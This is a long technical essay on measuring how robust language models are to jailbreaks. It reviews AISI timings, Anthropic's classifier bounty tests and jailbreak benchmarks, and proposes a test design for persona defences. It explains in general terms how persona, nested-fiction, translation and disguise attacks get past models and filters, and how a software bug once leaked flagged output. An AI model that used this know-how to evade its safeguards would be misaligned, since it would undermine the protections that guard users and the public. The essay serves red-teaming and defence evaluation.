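The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. An expert needed 10 minutes to find an attack that worked on biological misuse requests for one leading model, but more than 7 hours for another model released six months later. The two attacks worked about equally well, and AISI describes the difference in effort as roughly 40-fold.

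On the first model, the expert found and applied a publicly known vulnerability, while the second model required a new attack. The 10 minutes spent on the first model therefore exclude the time other people spent discovering the vulnerability. The comparison fairly measures what an attacker faces, since real attackers can also use public methods, but it does not show that inventing an attack became 40 times as hard.

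A ratio based on two timings is also very uncertain. If each timing comes from a single search, and success is equally likely in every hour of searching, the 95% interval for the ratio of the average times runs from about 1 to about 1,600. AISI names neither the models nor the attacks, which is sensible for security but prevents outsiders from checking the comparison.

The times also depend on the company and the kind of request. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of AISI said his team might need about 30 minutes for one provider's latest model and five hours for another's. He also said that a model can look robust in its developer's report and still produce toxic text for users soon after release, because companies defend against some kinds of request much more heavily than others. The 2023 personas often worked best on propaganda and prejudice, so a long search time for biological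 misuse is weak evidence of how quickly someone could find a persona that writes propaganda.

More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. In data from a public competition, models' scores on a test of scientific knowledge explained only about 10% of the variation in their robustness. AISI attributes the differences mainly to how much effort companies put into their safeguards.

Better tools can help experts find a jailbreak faster even if the safeguards stay the same. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Expert hours from different years are therefore comparable only if the experts had similar tools.

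### The 2025 test of constitutional classifiers

Constitutional classifiers are filters that run alongside the main model. Developers write a list of permitted and prohibited content, called a constitution, and language models use it to generate training examples for the filters. In the 2025 system, one classifier checked the user's prompt. Another scored the response as the model wrote it and stopped it if the score crossed a threshold.

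Anthropic ran a public test through HackerOne, a company that organises rewards for finding security flaws. It chose 405 people from 800 applicants, and about 183 were active. Participants had to find one jailbreak that would make the model answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The top reward was $15,000, and Anthropic paid $95,000 in total. Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs and a survey that participants spent 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417.

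A language model scored each answer by counting how many expected details it contained. Let *s*(*a*, *q*) be the score that attack *a* obtains on question *q*, and *s*₀(*q*) the average score of a model without safeguards. A universal jailbreak had to satisfy

*s*(*a*, *q*) ≥ ½ *s*₀(*q*), for all ten questions

None of the participants' 113 reports did so. Nine reports passed the half-detail threshold on more than six questions. When the researchers required as much detail as the model gave without safeguards, no report succeeded on more than five questions, and no participant succeeded on more than six across all their reports.

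The requirement to answer all ten questions is stricter than the paper's definition of a universal jailbreak, which refers to the "vast majority" of queries in a domain. Some of the nine reports might count as universal under a looser rule. But Sharma and colleagues think many of the highest-scoring answers were less useful than their scores suggest, because participants had mostly exploited weaknesses in the scoring.

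One report at first seemed to contain answers to everything, because an error in the surrounding software let through up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had flagged the response. Testing the classifier alone would have missed the error.

The system that achieved this result would have severely burdened ordinary users by refusing about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. A later version increased refusals by only 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In automated tests, it cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86% to less than 5%. Participants in the public test never attacked this version, so their thousands of hours are evidence about the earlier system, which refused far more.

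### Cheaper classifiers and a second round of tests

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic reduced these drawbacks. Its exchange classifier reads the response together with the prompt, because some harmful responses look harmless on their own. The production system first uses a probe, a weighted sum of the guarded model's activations, which takes almost no extra compute. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system then combines the two scores.

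Human attackers tested four systems, this time with eight questions. The researchers called an attack high-risk if it drew out answers at least half as detailed as the unguarded model's on more than five questions, and universal if it did so on all eight.

| System | Attempts | High-risk attacks | Universal attacks | Traffic refused | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% | 100% |
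| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two-stage classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Production system | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

(The last column gives the cost relative to the system in the first row.)

Attackers reported taking an average of 27 hours to find each of the four universal attacks on the first system. The one universal attack on the exchange classifier took 100 hours. Attackers spent about 1,736 hours in total on the production system, and the only high-risk attack took 30 hours.

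Cunningham and colleagues describe the production system as the most robust of the four, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for its low cost. If it had been as vulnerable per attempt as the first system, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 high-risk attacks and 1.1 universal ones on average. The chance of seeing at most one high-risk attack would have been 12%, and the chance of seeing no universal attack 32%. The evidence that it is more robust than the exchange classifier is weaker still, because the production system had one high-risk attack and the exchange classifier had two. The team also changed the questions and rewards during the series of tests, which could have made attackers more or less successful.

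### When nobody succeeds

If an attacker gives up after 40 hours, we know only that they would have needed more than 40 hours to succeed, not that success is impossible. Statisticians call such an observation censored.

A simple model gives an idea of how much a test without a success can establish. Suppose that every hour of work has the same small chance λ of producing a universal jailbreak. The probability of finding none in *H* hours is then

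P(no success) = e^(−λ*H*)

This probability is at least 5% when λ is at most about 3/*H*. For the production system, *H* is 1,736, so the test is compatible with a rate as high as one success per 580 hours of effort. For the 2025 test, the figure is one per 1,570 hours or so, or one per 1,080 if the total hours were at the low end of the estimate. A hundred people working ten hours each could supply 1,000 hours in a week.

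The model also unrealistically treats a beginner's hour as equal to an expert's, and an attacker's first hour as equal to their hundredth. The 4,720 hours average about 26 for each of the 183 active participants. The later universal attacks took an average of 27 hours on one system and 100 on another. If the 2025 system was similarly difficult, many participants may have stopped before they had a good chance of succeeding. The hours spent by the most skilled and persistent attackers are therefore more informative than the total.

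The two-stage system shows how much the choice of attackers can matter. Nobody in the reward programme found a universal jailbreak in 569,000 attempts, but experts outside the programme found some. Cunningham and colleagues say this took substantial effort and automated tools.

Rewards also affect the result. In the 2025 test, an answer earned money if it was at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's, so participants had little reason to develop a stronger attack. A working jailbreak might also be worth more than $15,000 to someone else. However, Anthropic told participants how the system was built. For most of the programme, it also told them which of their answers had passed, then let them try once more. A real attacker without expertise would have had less guidance.

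### Testing the model and testing the system

A persona can succeed against the model and still fail against the system. The model may take the role and begin a harmful answer, but the output filter has no role to play. It scores the text, and it can stop the answer whether a chemist or a pirate is supposedly giving it. For a single attempt,

P(user receives harm) = P(model produces harm) × P(filter misses it, given that the model produces it)

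Suppose, as an invented example, that a persona makes the model produce harmful answers 60% of the time and the filter misses one in 50 of them. The attack success rate is then 60% for the model alone and 1.2% for the whole system. The first rate measures how well the model resists the persona, and the second measures how often a harmful answer reaches the user. A low rate for the whole system therefore does not show that the model refused the role.

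Sharma and colleagues measured the layers separately by running a sample of the participants' prompts on several versions of the system. A model without safety training gave harmful answers to about 16% of the prompts, and the safety-trained model to about 14%. Adding the input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding the output classifier reduced it to 0.5%, so nearly all the protection came from the classifiers. The 16% is low probably because participants had changed their questions so much to get past the classifiers that even a model without safeguards seldom gave the answer they wanted.

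Participants said they had tried role-play, among many other methods, but the study gives no separate results for it. A persona does not hide a dangerous answer from a filter, so an attacker would probably have to combine it with a disguise. Disguises can make answers less accurate. When Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks that disguise both the request and the answer, Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and to 49% with the other.

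Filters protect only against the content their developers trained them to detect. The classifiers in both rounds of human tests covered weapons, so they would not stop a persona from producing propaganda. AISI notes that anyone who downloads an open-weight model can disable its filters. For such a model, only the result of testing the model alone matters.

### What the 2026 system cards report

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports the model's safety results, includes jailbreak tests run without the classifiers that protect the public product. One test uses a fixed set of prompts that other models wrote to jailbreak earlier GPT models, so for Astra they are transferred attacks. Astra refused more of the prompts than its predecessors did, but OpenAI acknowledges that the earlier models' lower refusal rates are expected because the prompts were designed to defeat them. Half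 of the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used to produce Astra's training data, which makes the test more demanding.

A second test uses attackers that adapt over several turns. Astra passes only if it gives no harmful help in any of the *n* attempts allowed. The test is similar to timing an attacker but counts attempts instead of hours, and Astra again did better than earlier models. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its jailbreak tests for cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI built this prompt set the same way as the fixed one, part of the gap comes from the choice of prompts.

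The jailbreak section of the Astra card does not report role-play separately. A 2026 Anthropic system card groups its harmful-request tests into single-turn and multi-turn conversations, also with no heading for role-play. Neither set of results therefore shows how well a model resists attack personas in particular.

Readers need to know which system a test covers, because the same model can be deployed with different safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. When Fable 5's classifiers block a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. A tester who does not record which model answered could mistake Opus 4.8's behaviour for Fable 5's.

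After Amazon researchers reported a way around these safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. That figure covers only one known attack, and the new classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests. On June 30, 2026, Anthropic said that nobody had yet discovered a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. By then, the public had been able to use the model for only about three days, because Anthropic released it on June 9 and suspended access after a US government order on June 12. Anthropic had also tested the cyber safeguards with internal and external attackers.

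People also disagree about what counts as a successful jailbreak. SecurityWeek reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator had published screenshots as evidence of a Fable 5 jailbreak. Anthropic replied that the screenshots did not demonstrate one, because a true jailbreak would have to get past the core safeguards and provide meaningful help.

A draft scale from Anthropic is meant to settle such disputes for cyberattacks. It scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to an attacker's existing abilities, how many tasks it works on, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others can obtain it. Unlike a single search time, the last two scores separate the effort of finding a jailbreak from the effort of reusing it. A persona that took an expert 100 hours to find would score low on availability while it stayed secret, but would get the highest score once someone posted it online.

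## When two attack success rates can be compared

Few studies measure how long attackers take. Most report an attack success rate. Personas drew harmful answers from GPT-4 42.5% of the time in a 2023 study, and from Qwen 3 32B 83% of the time in a 2026 study. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that comparisons of success rates often fail to support the conclusions people draw from them.

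An attack success rate can be treated as an estimate of the probability that an attack succeeds. That probability depends on a definition of success, a population of harmful requests, and conditions such as how many tries the attacker gets. Two measured rates can show which model is safer, or which attack is stronger, if the underlying probabilities are worth comparing (conceptual coherence) and each rate measures its probability accurately (measurement validity). A medical trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one would lack conceptual coherence. Enrolling more patients or reporting confidence intervals would not fix this, because both address only chance variation between samples.

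The argument doesn't apply to a tester who only wants to show that a jailbreak exists, since one harmful answer is enough for that. Comparing attacks that had different numbers of tries can also be informative. Extra tries can't lower the share of requests on which an attack succeeds at least once. So if attack A succeeds on more requests in one try than attack B does in 50, A is the stronger attack per try, provided the requests are the same and the judge is accurate.

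### Whether the requests are harmful

Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 requests from a large comparison of jailbreaks by Chu and colleagues. The requests were supposed to break AI companies' usage policies, and models complied with 31% to 52% of them without any jailbreak. That compliance may partly reflect harmless requests, such as one that only asks for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that complying with one of the ten requests about political activities would clearly break OpenAI's policy, that seven were borderline, and that two were clearly acceptable. Chu and colleagues had reported a success rate above 80% for this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

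Many of the requests in the 2023 persona study were also mild, so its rates measure how often a persona gets the model to produce prohibited content in reply to mostly mild questions. Rates on AdvBench measure how often a persona gets the model to give harmful help that the request explicitly asks for. The 42.5% for GPT-4 in 2023 and the 5.0% for GPT-4o-mini on AdvBench in 2025 therefore measure different things, and the gap between them is not evidence that OpenAI's models became safer.

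Comparing success rates between harm categories within one study has the same problem, because nobody has matched the requests for difficulty. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that the comparison would make sense if each category's requests were a sample of what people send to a deployed model. The difference would then describe how often each kind of harm occurs in use.

### One try or forty-five

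The number of tries can change a success rate even more than the choice of requests. Huang and colleagues reported in 2023 that their method, which varies the settings that control randomness in a model's output, succeeded on 89% of requests to Llama 2 13B. The string search by Zou and colleagues succeeded on 31%. But Huang and colleagues generated 392 responses per request with their method and judged the most promising one, while the string search got only one response per request. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that even a 1% chance of success per response gives a 98% chance of at least one success in 392 independent tries.

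They also tested repetition without any jailbreak, sending the 160 requests from Chu and colleagues to Llama 2 7B 50 times each with the randomness set very high. At least one try succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in the original comparison had scored 88% on this model, with a different judge. Since many of the 160 requests are not really harmful, the 83% is weak evidence of how dangerous Llama 2 is. It does show that a jailbreak given about 50 tries per request should be compared with a baseline given as many.

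The same arithmetic applies to personas. In the 2023 study, each model's 45 responses to a request came from 15 prompts based on five personas. Suppose that 5% of the responses are harmful. If every response is an independent try, the share of requests that succeed at least once is

1 − (1 − 0.05)⁴⁵ ≈ 90%

A tester could report the same model at 5% or at 90%, and both figures would be correct. But the responses are rarely independent, because many of them share a persona or a request. If the model never accepts a particular persona, all nine responses with that persona fail together. The table shows how much this matters when the average stays at 5%:

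| What decides whether a response is harmful | Independent chances per request | Requests with at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| Chance, separately for each response | 45 | 90% |
| The wording of the persona prompt | 15 | 54% |
| The persona | 5 | 23% |
| The request | 1 | 5% |

In the last row, one request in 20 succeeds every time and the others never do, so repeated attempts do not raise the success rate. Readers therefore cannot infer from the average alone how often a persistent attacker would succeed.

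Shah and colleagues' results by category can be scored both ways. On average, 42.5% of GPT-4's responses were harmful, and 37 of the 43 requests (86%) succeeded at least once in 45 tries. If each response had an independent 42.5% chance of being harmful, practically every request would have succeeded at least once. Vicuna's average was lower, at 35.9%, but 38 of its requests succeeded at least once. The order of the two models therefore depends on the scoring, though they differ by only one request on the second score. Claude 2 is the most vulnerable on both scores, with 42 requests succeeding at least once.

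When an attack has several versions, its success rate can be the average across versions, the rate for the best version, or the share of requests that succeed with at least one version. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, tested PAIR, an attack in which one model repeatedly revises a prompt for another. They used three templates (role-play, logical appeal and appeal to authority) with one, two or three rounds of revision, giving nine versions. On Mistral-7B, the average version succeeded on 39.7% of 100 requests and the best version on 69%, while 88% of the requests succeeded with at least one version. The role-play template reached 53% after three rounds, which would look strong compared with the average but weak compared with the best version.

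For a set of *M* personas and *N* requests, with one response to each combination, the corresponding figures are

average persona = (1/*M*) Σ ASR(*p*)

best persona = max over *p* of ASR(*p*)

any persona = (number of requests that succeed with at least one persona) / *N*

These figures apply to different attackers. The average applies to someone who picks a persona from the set at random, the best to someone who copies the persona with the strongest reputation, and the last to someone who keeps trying personas until one works. The best persona's rate is also slightly inflated if the tester chose it on the same requests used to report its success, because part of its lead may be luck. The 2025 search by Zhang and colleagues avoided this by choosing personas on a separate set of prompts. The 2023 study has no best persona in this sense, because GPT-4 wrote each persona for one category.

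### Correcting GPT-4's rate for judge errors

All these figures assume that the judge is right. Let α be the true share of harmful responses, *r* the judge's recall (the share of harmful responses that it catches) and *f* its false-positive rate (the share of harmless responses that it wrongly marks as harmful). The rate that the tester observes is, on average,

observed rate = *r*α + *f*(1 − α)

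Chouldechova and colleagues show that two attack success rates may not be comparable even if the judge is equally accurate on both models. In their example, two models each give harmful responses half the time, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. It misses more harmful responses from the first model and wrongly flags more harmless responses from the second, so their measured rates are 46% and 60%.

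Shah and colleagues checked their judge against 300 responses that they had labelled themselves. Its precision (the share of the responses it marked as harmful that really were) was 91%, and its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 76%. Recall follows from the other two:

*r* = F1 × precision / (2 × precision − F1) = 0.76 × 0.91 / (1.82 − 0.76) ≈ 65%

(The paper gives 66%, and the difference is rounding.) If these figures hold for GPT-4's persona responses, then 91% of the 42.5% were truly harmful, and they made up about 65% of all the harmful responses:

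0.425 × 0.91 / 0.65 ≈ 59%

A weakness of this correction is that precision depends on how common harm is. The same judge will have lower precision on a model that is rarely harmful, because false alarms then make up more of what it flags. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend rearranging the first formula instead:

α = (observed rate − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

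The published figures imply that the judge wrongly flagged about 8 of the 180 harmless responses in the check, so *f* is about 4.4% and the corrected rate is 62%. The correction method also gives a confidence interval of about 53% to 72%, which allows for the small number of labelled responses. The interval widens to about 44% to 82% if it also allows for the study having only 43 requests, so the observed 42.5% looks much more precise than it is.

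Both corrections assume that the judge makes errors at the same rates on GPT-4's persona responses as on the labelled sample, which included responses with and without personas. There is good evidence that these rates varied. The judge flagged only 0.23% of GPT-4's responses to direct requests, so its false-positive rate there cannot have been 4.4%. Using that rate in the formula gives an impossible harmful rate of −7%. Most of the false positives probably came from persona responses. If so, *f* is higher for those responses and their true harmful rate is somewhat below 62%. Recall also varied, since the judge flagged all 45 of GPT-4's responses for cult behaviour and ableism and so cannot have missed a third of the harmful ones.

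The judge's recall may also differ between models, especially as GPT-4 was judging its own responses as well as other models'. Even a fairly small difference would matter. If both GPT-4 and Vicuna gave harmful responses 59% of the time, a judge with 91% precision on both would still produce the published gap if it caught 66% of GPT-4's harmful responses and 55% of Vicuna's. Chouldechova and colleagues cite another group's test in which changing the judge reversed which model appeared more vulnerable. A rule-based judge gave a jailbreak a success rate of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%.

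Correcting both models with the same error rates cannot fix this and can make it worse. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested shared corrections on exam questions, using two models whose true scores were known. In one comparison, the correction ranked the wrong model higher with high confidence. The formula divides by *r* − *f*, so any mismatch between the models grows as the judge gets worse. For the 2023 judge, *r* − *f* is about 0.62, which would magnify a mismatch about 1.6 times.

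A recall of 66% is not unusually low for a chat model acting as a judge. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) found that three such judges had recall between 6% and 65%, while a classifier trained for the task had 97%. The classifier raised more false alarms, with a precision of 83.5%.

False alarms inflate the success rate most when a single flagged response counts as a success. With *f* at 4.4%, a judge would flag at least one of 45 harmless responses 87% of the time if its errors were independent, which is almost exactly the share of requests that succeeded at least once on GPT-4. False alarms could easily explain some of that result, but probably not all of it, because six requests had no flagged responses and the rate without personas was very low. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) recommends collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the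 first. Two of GPT-4's 37 successful requests and three of Vicuna's 38 had only one flagged response, so both models would score 35 if success required two.

That recommendation comes from an audit with 6,642 human labels. The researchers labelled only responses that one automated judge had flagged, and they report that people considered just 1,437 of these harmful. Four other judges did little better than chance on a balanced selection. This probably makes judges look worse than they are in ordinary use, because the selection left out plain refusals, which are the easiest to classify. The audit's finding about repeated tries is still relevant, since flagged responses determine such a score. In one comparison, an attack that samples many responses had the highest success rate before the researchers corrected for precision and the lowest afterwards.

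### Eight attacks and three judges

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested how much these choices matter within a single benchmark. They ran eight attacks on Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B, with the same 50 AdvBench requests, and scored the results in three ways. One was a search for refusal phrases, a method whose faults had already distorted a test of self-reminders. Another was the classifier from the study by Huang and colleagues. The last was Qwen3-30B, following written criteria that reward specific and convincing answers and give refusals a score of zero. These are the average success rates over the three models for some of the attacks:

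| Attack | No refusal phrase | Classifier | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into rare languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Nested fiction | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| None (direct request) | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

Translation ranks first among the eight attacks when two of the judges score the responses, and last when Qwen3-30B does. The researchers read 50 of Vicuna's responses to this attack and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, neither refusing it nor helping with it.

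Nested fiction is the closest of these attacks to role-play, so its results matter more for personas. The classifier found no successes in 150 cases, while Qwen3-30B found 56. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that judges may score narrative text differently, although differences in the definition of success could also explain the gap. If the classifier misses harmful content in a story, it could also miss harmful content in a reply given in character. A developer who used it to test a persona defence might then find almost no successful attacks with or without the defence.

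Changing the number of responses allowed per request reversed another ranking. On Vicuna, an attack that rewrites the request succeeded 64% of the time with up to 25 responses, and nested fiction succeeded 32% of the time with one. When both were allowed at most five, rewriting fell to 16% and nested fiction rose to 66%. The change also cut rewriting from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses may not account for the whole reversal.

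The researchers also sent the 50 requests to Llama 2 with no attack, 100 times each, at the default randomness setting of Ollama, a program for running models locally. With one response per request, no request had succeeded according to any judge. With 100 responses per request, the success rate was 100% by refusal phrases, 80% by the classifier and 50% by Qwen3-30B. The 100% means that every request had at least one response without a listed phrase, and some of those responses were incoherent.

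The 50% figure is harder to interpret. A judge that wrongly flagged only 0.7% of harmless responses would produce about that figure over 100 independent tries, even if the model never gave harmful help. A manual reading put the rate at about 42%, so many of the successes were probably real, but the researchers describe this reading as informal and subjective. They also did not validate Qwen3-30B as a judge, repeat the complete experiment, or fully specify which responses each judge saw. Qwen3-30B also helped construct two of the eight attacks. The study is good evidence that such choices can reverse a ranking, but much weaker evidence about which attack is best.

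Repeated direct requests also help check the persona results. Without a persona, the judge flagged only two of GPT-4's responses, so at most two of the 43 requests succeeded, compared with 37 with personas. Each request had 45 tries with personas and only 20 without, but even if the extra tries had tripled the successes without a persona, there would have been at most six. Repetition alone therefore does not explain the difference.

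## How to tell a safeguard from a weak attack

A tester can avoid most of the problems of comparing different studies by running an attack with and without the defence and changing nothing else. The result is still only as informative as the attack. The main studies since 2023 compare as follows:

| Defence and study | Attack | Harmful answers without the defence | Attack adapted to the defence? | Judge | Over-refusal measured? |
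|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Shah and colleagues) | GPT-4's personas | 36–61% | No defence tested | GPT-4 | No |
| Safety instruction (Zhang and colleagues) | Personas from a search on the same model, without the defence | 4–5% on AdvBench, 29–34% on TrustLLM | No | Refusal classifier | No |
| Self-reminder (Niloy and Rahaman) | 10 role-play prompts and 10 obscured ones | 45–50%, by a faulty rule | No | Refusal phrases and length | No |
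| Persona training (Li and colleagues) | Personas from a separate search | 60% on Qwen, 30% on Llama | No | WildGuard | Yes, but without personas |
| Activation capping (Lu and colleagues) | The 2023 personas | 83% on Qwen, 65% on Llama | No | DeepSeek-V3 | No |
| Twelve defences (Nasr and colleagues) | Automated attacks and people | 75–100% for the two prompting methods | Yes | Automated, with a manual check of successes | Yes, at least for filters |
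| Constitutional classifiers (Sharma and colleagues) | People looking for a universal jailbreak | 14% on a sample of their prompts | Yes | Language model counting expected details | Yes |

Nobody adapted an attack to any of the four defences tested against personas. The two teams that used adaptive attackers did not report results for personas separately. No study combined a persona attack that works on the undefended model, a new search for attacks with the defence in place, a judge of harmful content, and a test of the defence on harmless role-play.

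The 14% for constitutional classifiers probably reflects how much participants had changed their questions to get past the classifiers, although it looks like the result of a weak attack. An attack adapted to a defence can give a misleadingly low baseline when it is run with the defence off, so testers need a separate attack designed for the undefended model.

A weak attack can also make a useful defence look useless. Li and colleagues tested SmoothLLM, which runs several randomly altered copies of a prompt and goes by the majority of the responses. On the StrongREJECT requests, it halved the attack success rate against Qwen, from 77.3% to 38.7%. Against Llama, the same personas succeeded only 19.5% of the time without SmoothLLM and 21.1% with it. But on the three request sets where the attack succeeded more than 40% of the time against undefended Llama, SmoothLLM lowered the rate by 7 to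 15 percentage points.

### The core test

A test that avoids these problems needs four attack success rates. The tester runs transferred personas with the defence off and on, then searches for new personas in each of those two conditions. The study of persona training already contains three of the four for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over seven request sets:

| Personas | Untrained model | Trained model |
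|---|---|---|
| From a separate search | 30.2% | 5.2% |
| From the same algorithm, run on the model itself | 54.7% | Not tested |

The top row shows the usual test of a defence. Because a figure is missing, a reader cannot tell whether an attacker who searched again would succeed about 5% or about 50% of the time.

The new searches should use the exact configuration under test, including the model version, the system prompt, the position of the persona, the randomness settings and any filters. Both should also have the same budget. The search in *Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts* began with 35 personas, added ten in each of 40 rounds, and tried every persona on 200 requests, for a total of 87,000 responses from the target model. If the search on the defended model got only half as many responses, some of the apparent protection could come from the smaller budget.

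The number of rounds doesn't fully describe an attack's budget, because some search methods work faster than others. Li and colleagues ran their own algorithm and an older genetic algorithm with the same starting personas and number of rounds. On Qwen, theirs reached an average attack success rate of nearly 90% within ten rounds, while the older one needed more than 25. The older algorithm also often stopped improving while theirs kept finding stronger personas, so a search that has levelled off is weak evidence that no stronger persona exists.

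The starting personas also matter. Zhang and colleagues found that a pool of similar characters improved little over 20 rounds, even though it began with lower refusal rates than another pool that improved steadily. A tester should start with varied characters and include the transferred personas among them. An attacker could always keep using the transferred personas, so if the new search ends with a clearly lower success rate than theirs on the defended model, the search has failed.

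A search can also fail for lack of feedback. If the defended model flatly refuses every persona, they all get the same score, and the search can only choose among them at random. When Nasr and colleagues attacked filters, they gave the attacker the filter's confidence score as well as its verdict, so a near miss scored better than a clear failure. In a persona search, a graded harm score could provide similar feedback.

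The requests and the judge should stay the same in all four tests, but the personas can differ with the defence off and on, because each new search finds the ones that work best in its own condition. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends a similar approach for measuring what a model is capable of. It was published by NAAIMES, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union. It advises evaluators to adapt the prompts for these measurements, but always to score responses by the same criteria. If a prompt works badly on a model, evaluators learn little about what the model could do with a better one. The guidance excludes tests of safeguards, but the same reasoning applies to them.

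### Three invented results

Suppose that a tester uses 300 harmful requests that played no part in the searches, and that the undefended model gives harmful answers to 2% of them when they are sent directly. The table gives attack success rates for three possible outcomes, all invented:

| Outcome | Transferred personas, defence off | Transferred personas, defence on | New search, defence off | New search, defence on |
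|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak attack | 4% | 2% | 6% | 3% |
| Defence stops only old personas | 60% | 4% | 70% | 62% |
| Defence holds within the budget | 60% | 4% | 70% | 7% |

A developer who reported only the result for transferred personas with the defence on would publish 2%, 4% or 4%, depending on which of the three defences they tested. These figures are almost the same, but the correct conclusions about the three defences are very different.

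In the weak-attack case, even the new search produced only 18 harmful answers with the defence off. The defence halved that number, but chance could explain a difference of nine answers in 300. The test therefore shows very little about the defence. The undefended model may already resist personas well, in which case the defence can add little, and any over-refusal makes the model less useful with no benefit in return. Or the search may have been poor, which the tester could check by running it on a model known to be vulnerable.

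The defence that stops only old personas prevents 93% of the successes of transferred personas, but only 11% of the successes of personas found by the new search. It could still be worth using against people who copy well-known personas from the internet, but the developer should not claim that it stops persona attacks in general. Even the 8-point difference after the new searches is uncertain, because a search involves chance, and a second run on the defended model might have found a persona that works 70% of the time.

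When the defence holds, the new search's successes fall from 210 to 21. The same search did well with the defence off, so a fault in the search is a less likely explanation. A larger budget could still change the result, and recording the success rate during the search gives the tester some idea of whether it would. If the rate was 1% after ten rounds, 3% after 20, 5% after 30 and 7% after 40, the search was still improving when it stopped, and an attacker with 80 rounds would probably do better.

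Transferred personas can be weak even when a new search finds strong ones, as happened with Zhang and colleagues' starting personas on GPT-4o. In that case, only the two new searches provide much evidence about the defence.

### Controls

The four rates can show that a defence lowers attack success, but not why. Five further conditions help to separate the possible reasons:

| Control | What it distinguishes |
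|---|---|
| Harmful request sent directly | Resistance to personas from general caution |
| Harmful request with a harmless persona | The effect of the villain from the effect of any character |
| Harmless request with a villainous persona | Refusing harm from refusing the role |
| Neutral instruction of the same length | The meaning of a safety instruction from the effect of extra text |
| Persona combined with another attack | Protection against the persona alone from protection against its wider use |

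Testers should run the direct requests before they choose which model to defend. Niloy and Rahaman tested their self-reminder on Mistral-7B, which often answered direct requests harmfully, and on Llama-3.1-8B, which rarely answered role-play prompts harmfully. Neither model was well suited to testing resistance to personas. Gemma2-9B was the best candidate of their seven models. By their content judge's ratings, it gave harmful answers to 0% of direct requests and 14% of role-play prompts. Role-play succeeded at most 6% of the time on the other four models, so these prompts could not have tested a persona defence well on any of them.

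Testing a harmless persona shows how much playing any character changes the model's answers. Zhang and colleagues took their 35 starting personas from descriptions of characters in novels and films, with names and background details removed. Nobody had written these characters as attacks, but the most effective one roughly halved GPT-4o-mini's refusals on AdvBench. If a librarian persona weakens a model's refusals as much as a crime boss persona does, a defence that only detects criminal personas will miss much of the problem.

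For the opposite control, the tester gives the crime boss a harmless task that the character cannot easily make harmful, such as explaining how to bake bread. A question about politics would be a poor choice because an extremist character could turn it into propaganda, as happened with many of the mild questions in the 2023 study. The tester should record separately whether the model plays the role and whether it completes the task. Some users will not mind if the model explains how to bake bread in its own voice, but a role-play service would count that as a failure.

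The neutral instruction is like a placebo in a drug trial. Park and colleagues' tests with ordinary personalities showed that extra text can change how often an attack succeeds even if it doesn't mention safety. This control would be especially useful for the safety instruction that Zhang and colleagues tested, because that instruction opens by calling the model a helpful assistant, which could weaken a persona by itself. A good control would keep that opening and replace the rest with something irrelevant, such as a rule about date formats. GPT-4o might have refused more often with this control too.

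Other kinds of defence need a different placebo. For activation capping, it could be a change of the same size in a random direction. For persona training, it could be the same amount of training on examples unrelated to personas.

A persona that does little alone can make another attack much stronger, as happened with persuasion on Llama-3.1-8B. Zhang and colleagues found a similar effect on GPT-4o with requests that used Arabic transliteration. Adding the persona raised attack success from 26.9% to 51.0%, while refusals fell only from 90.0% to 68.3%. To check for this effect, the tester should run the other attack with and without the persona, each with the defence off and on.

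The search should also test personas in combination with the other attack, because the persona that works best alone may not work best in combination. On GPT-4o-mini, the persona selected for eliciting harmful answers did not make persuasion more successful on TrustLLM. The persona selected for reducing refusals elicited less harm when used alone, but it raised persuasion's success by 9 points.

### How many personas and requests

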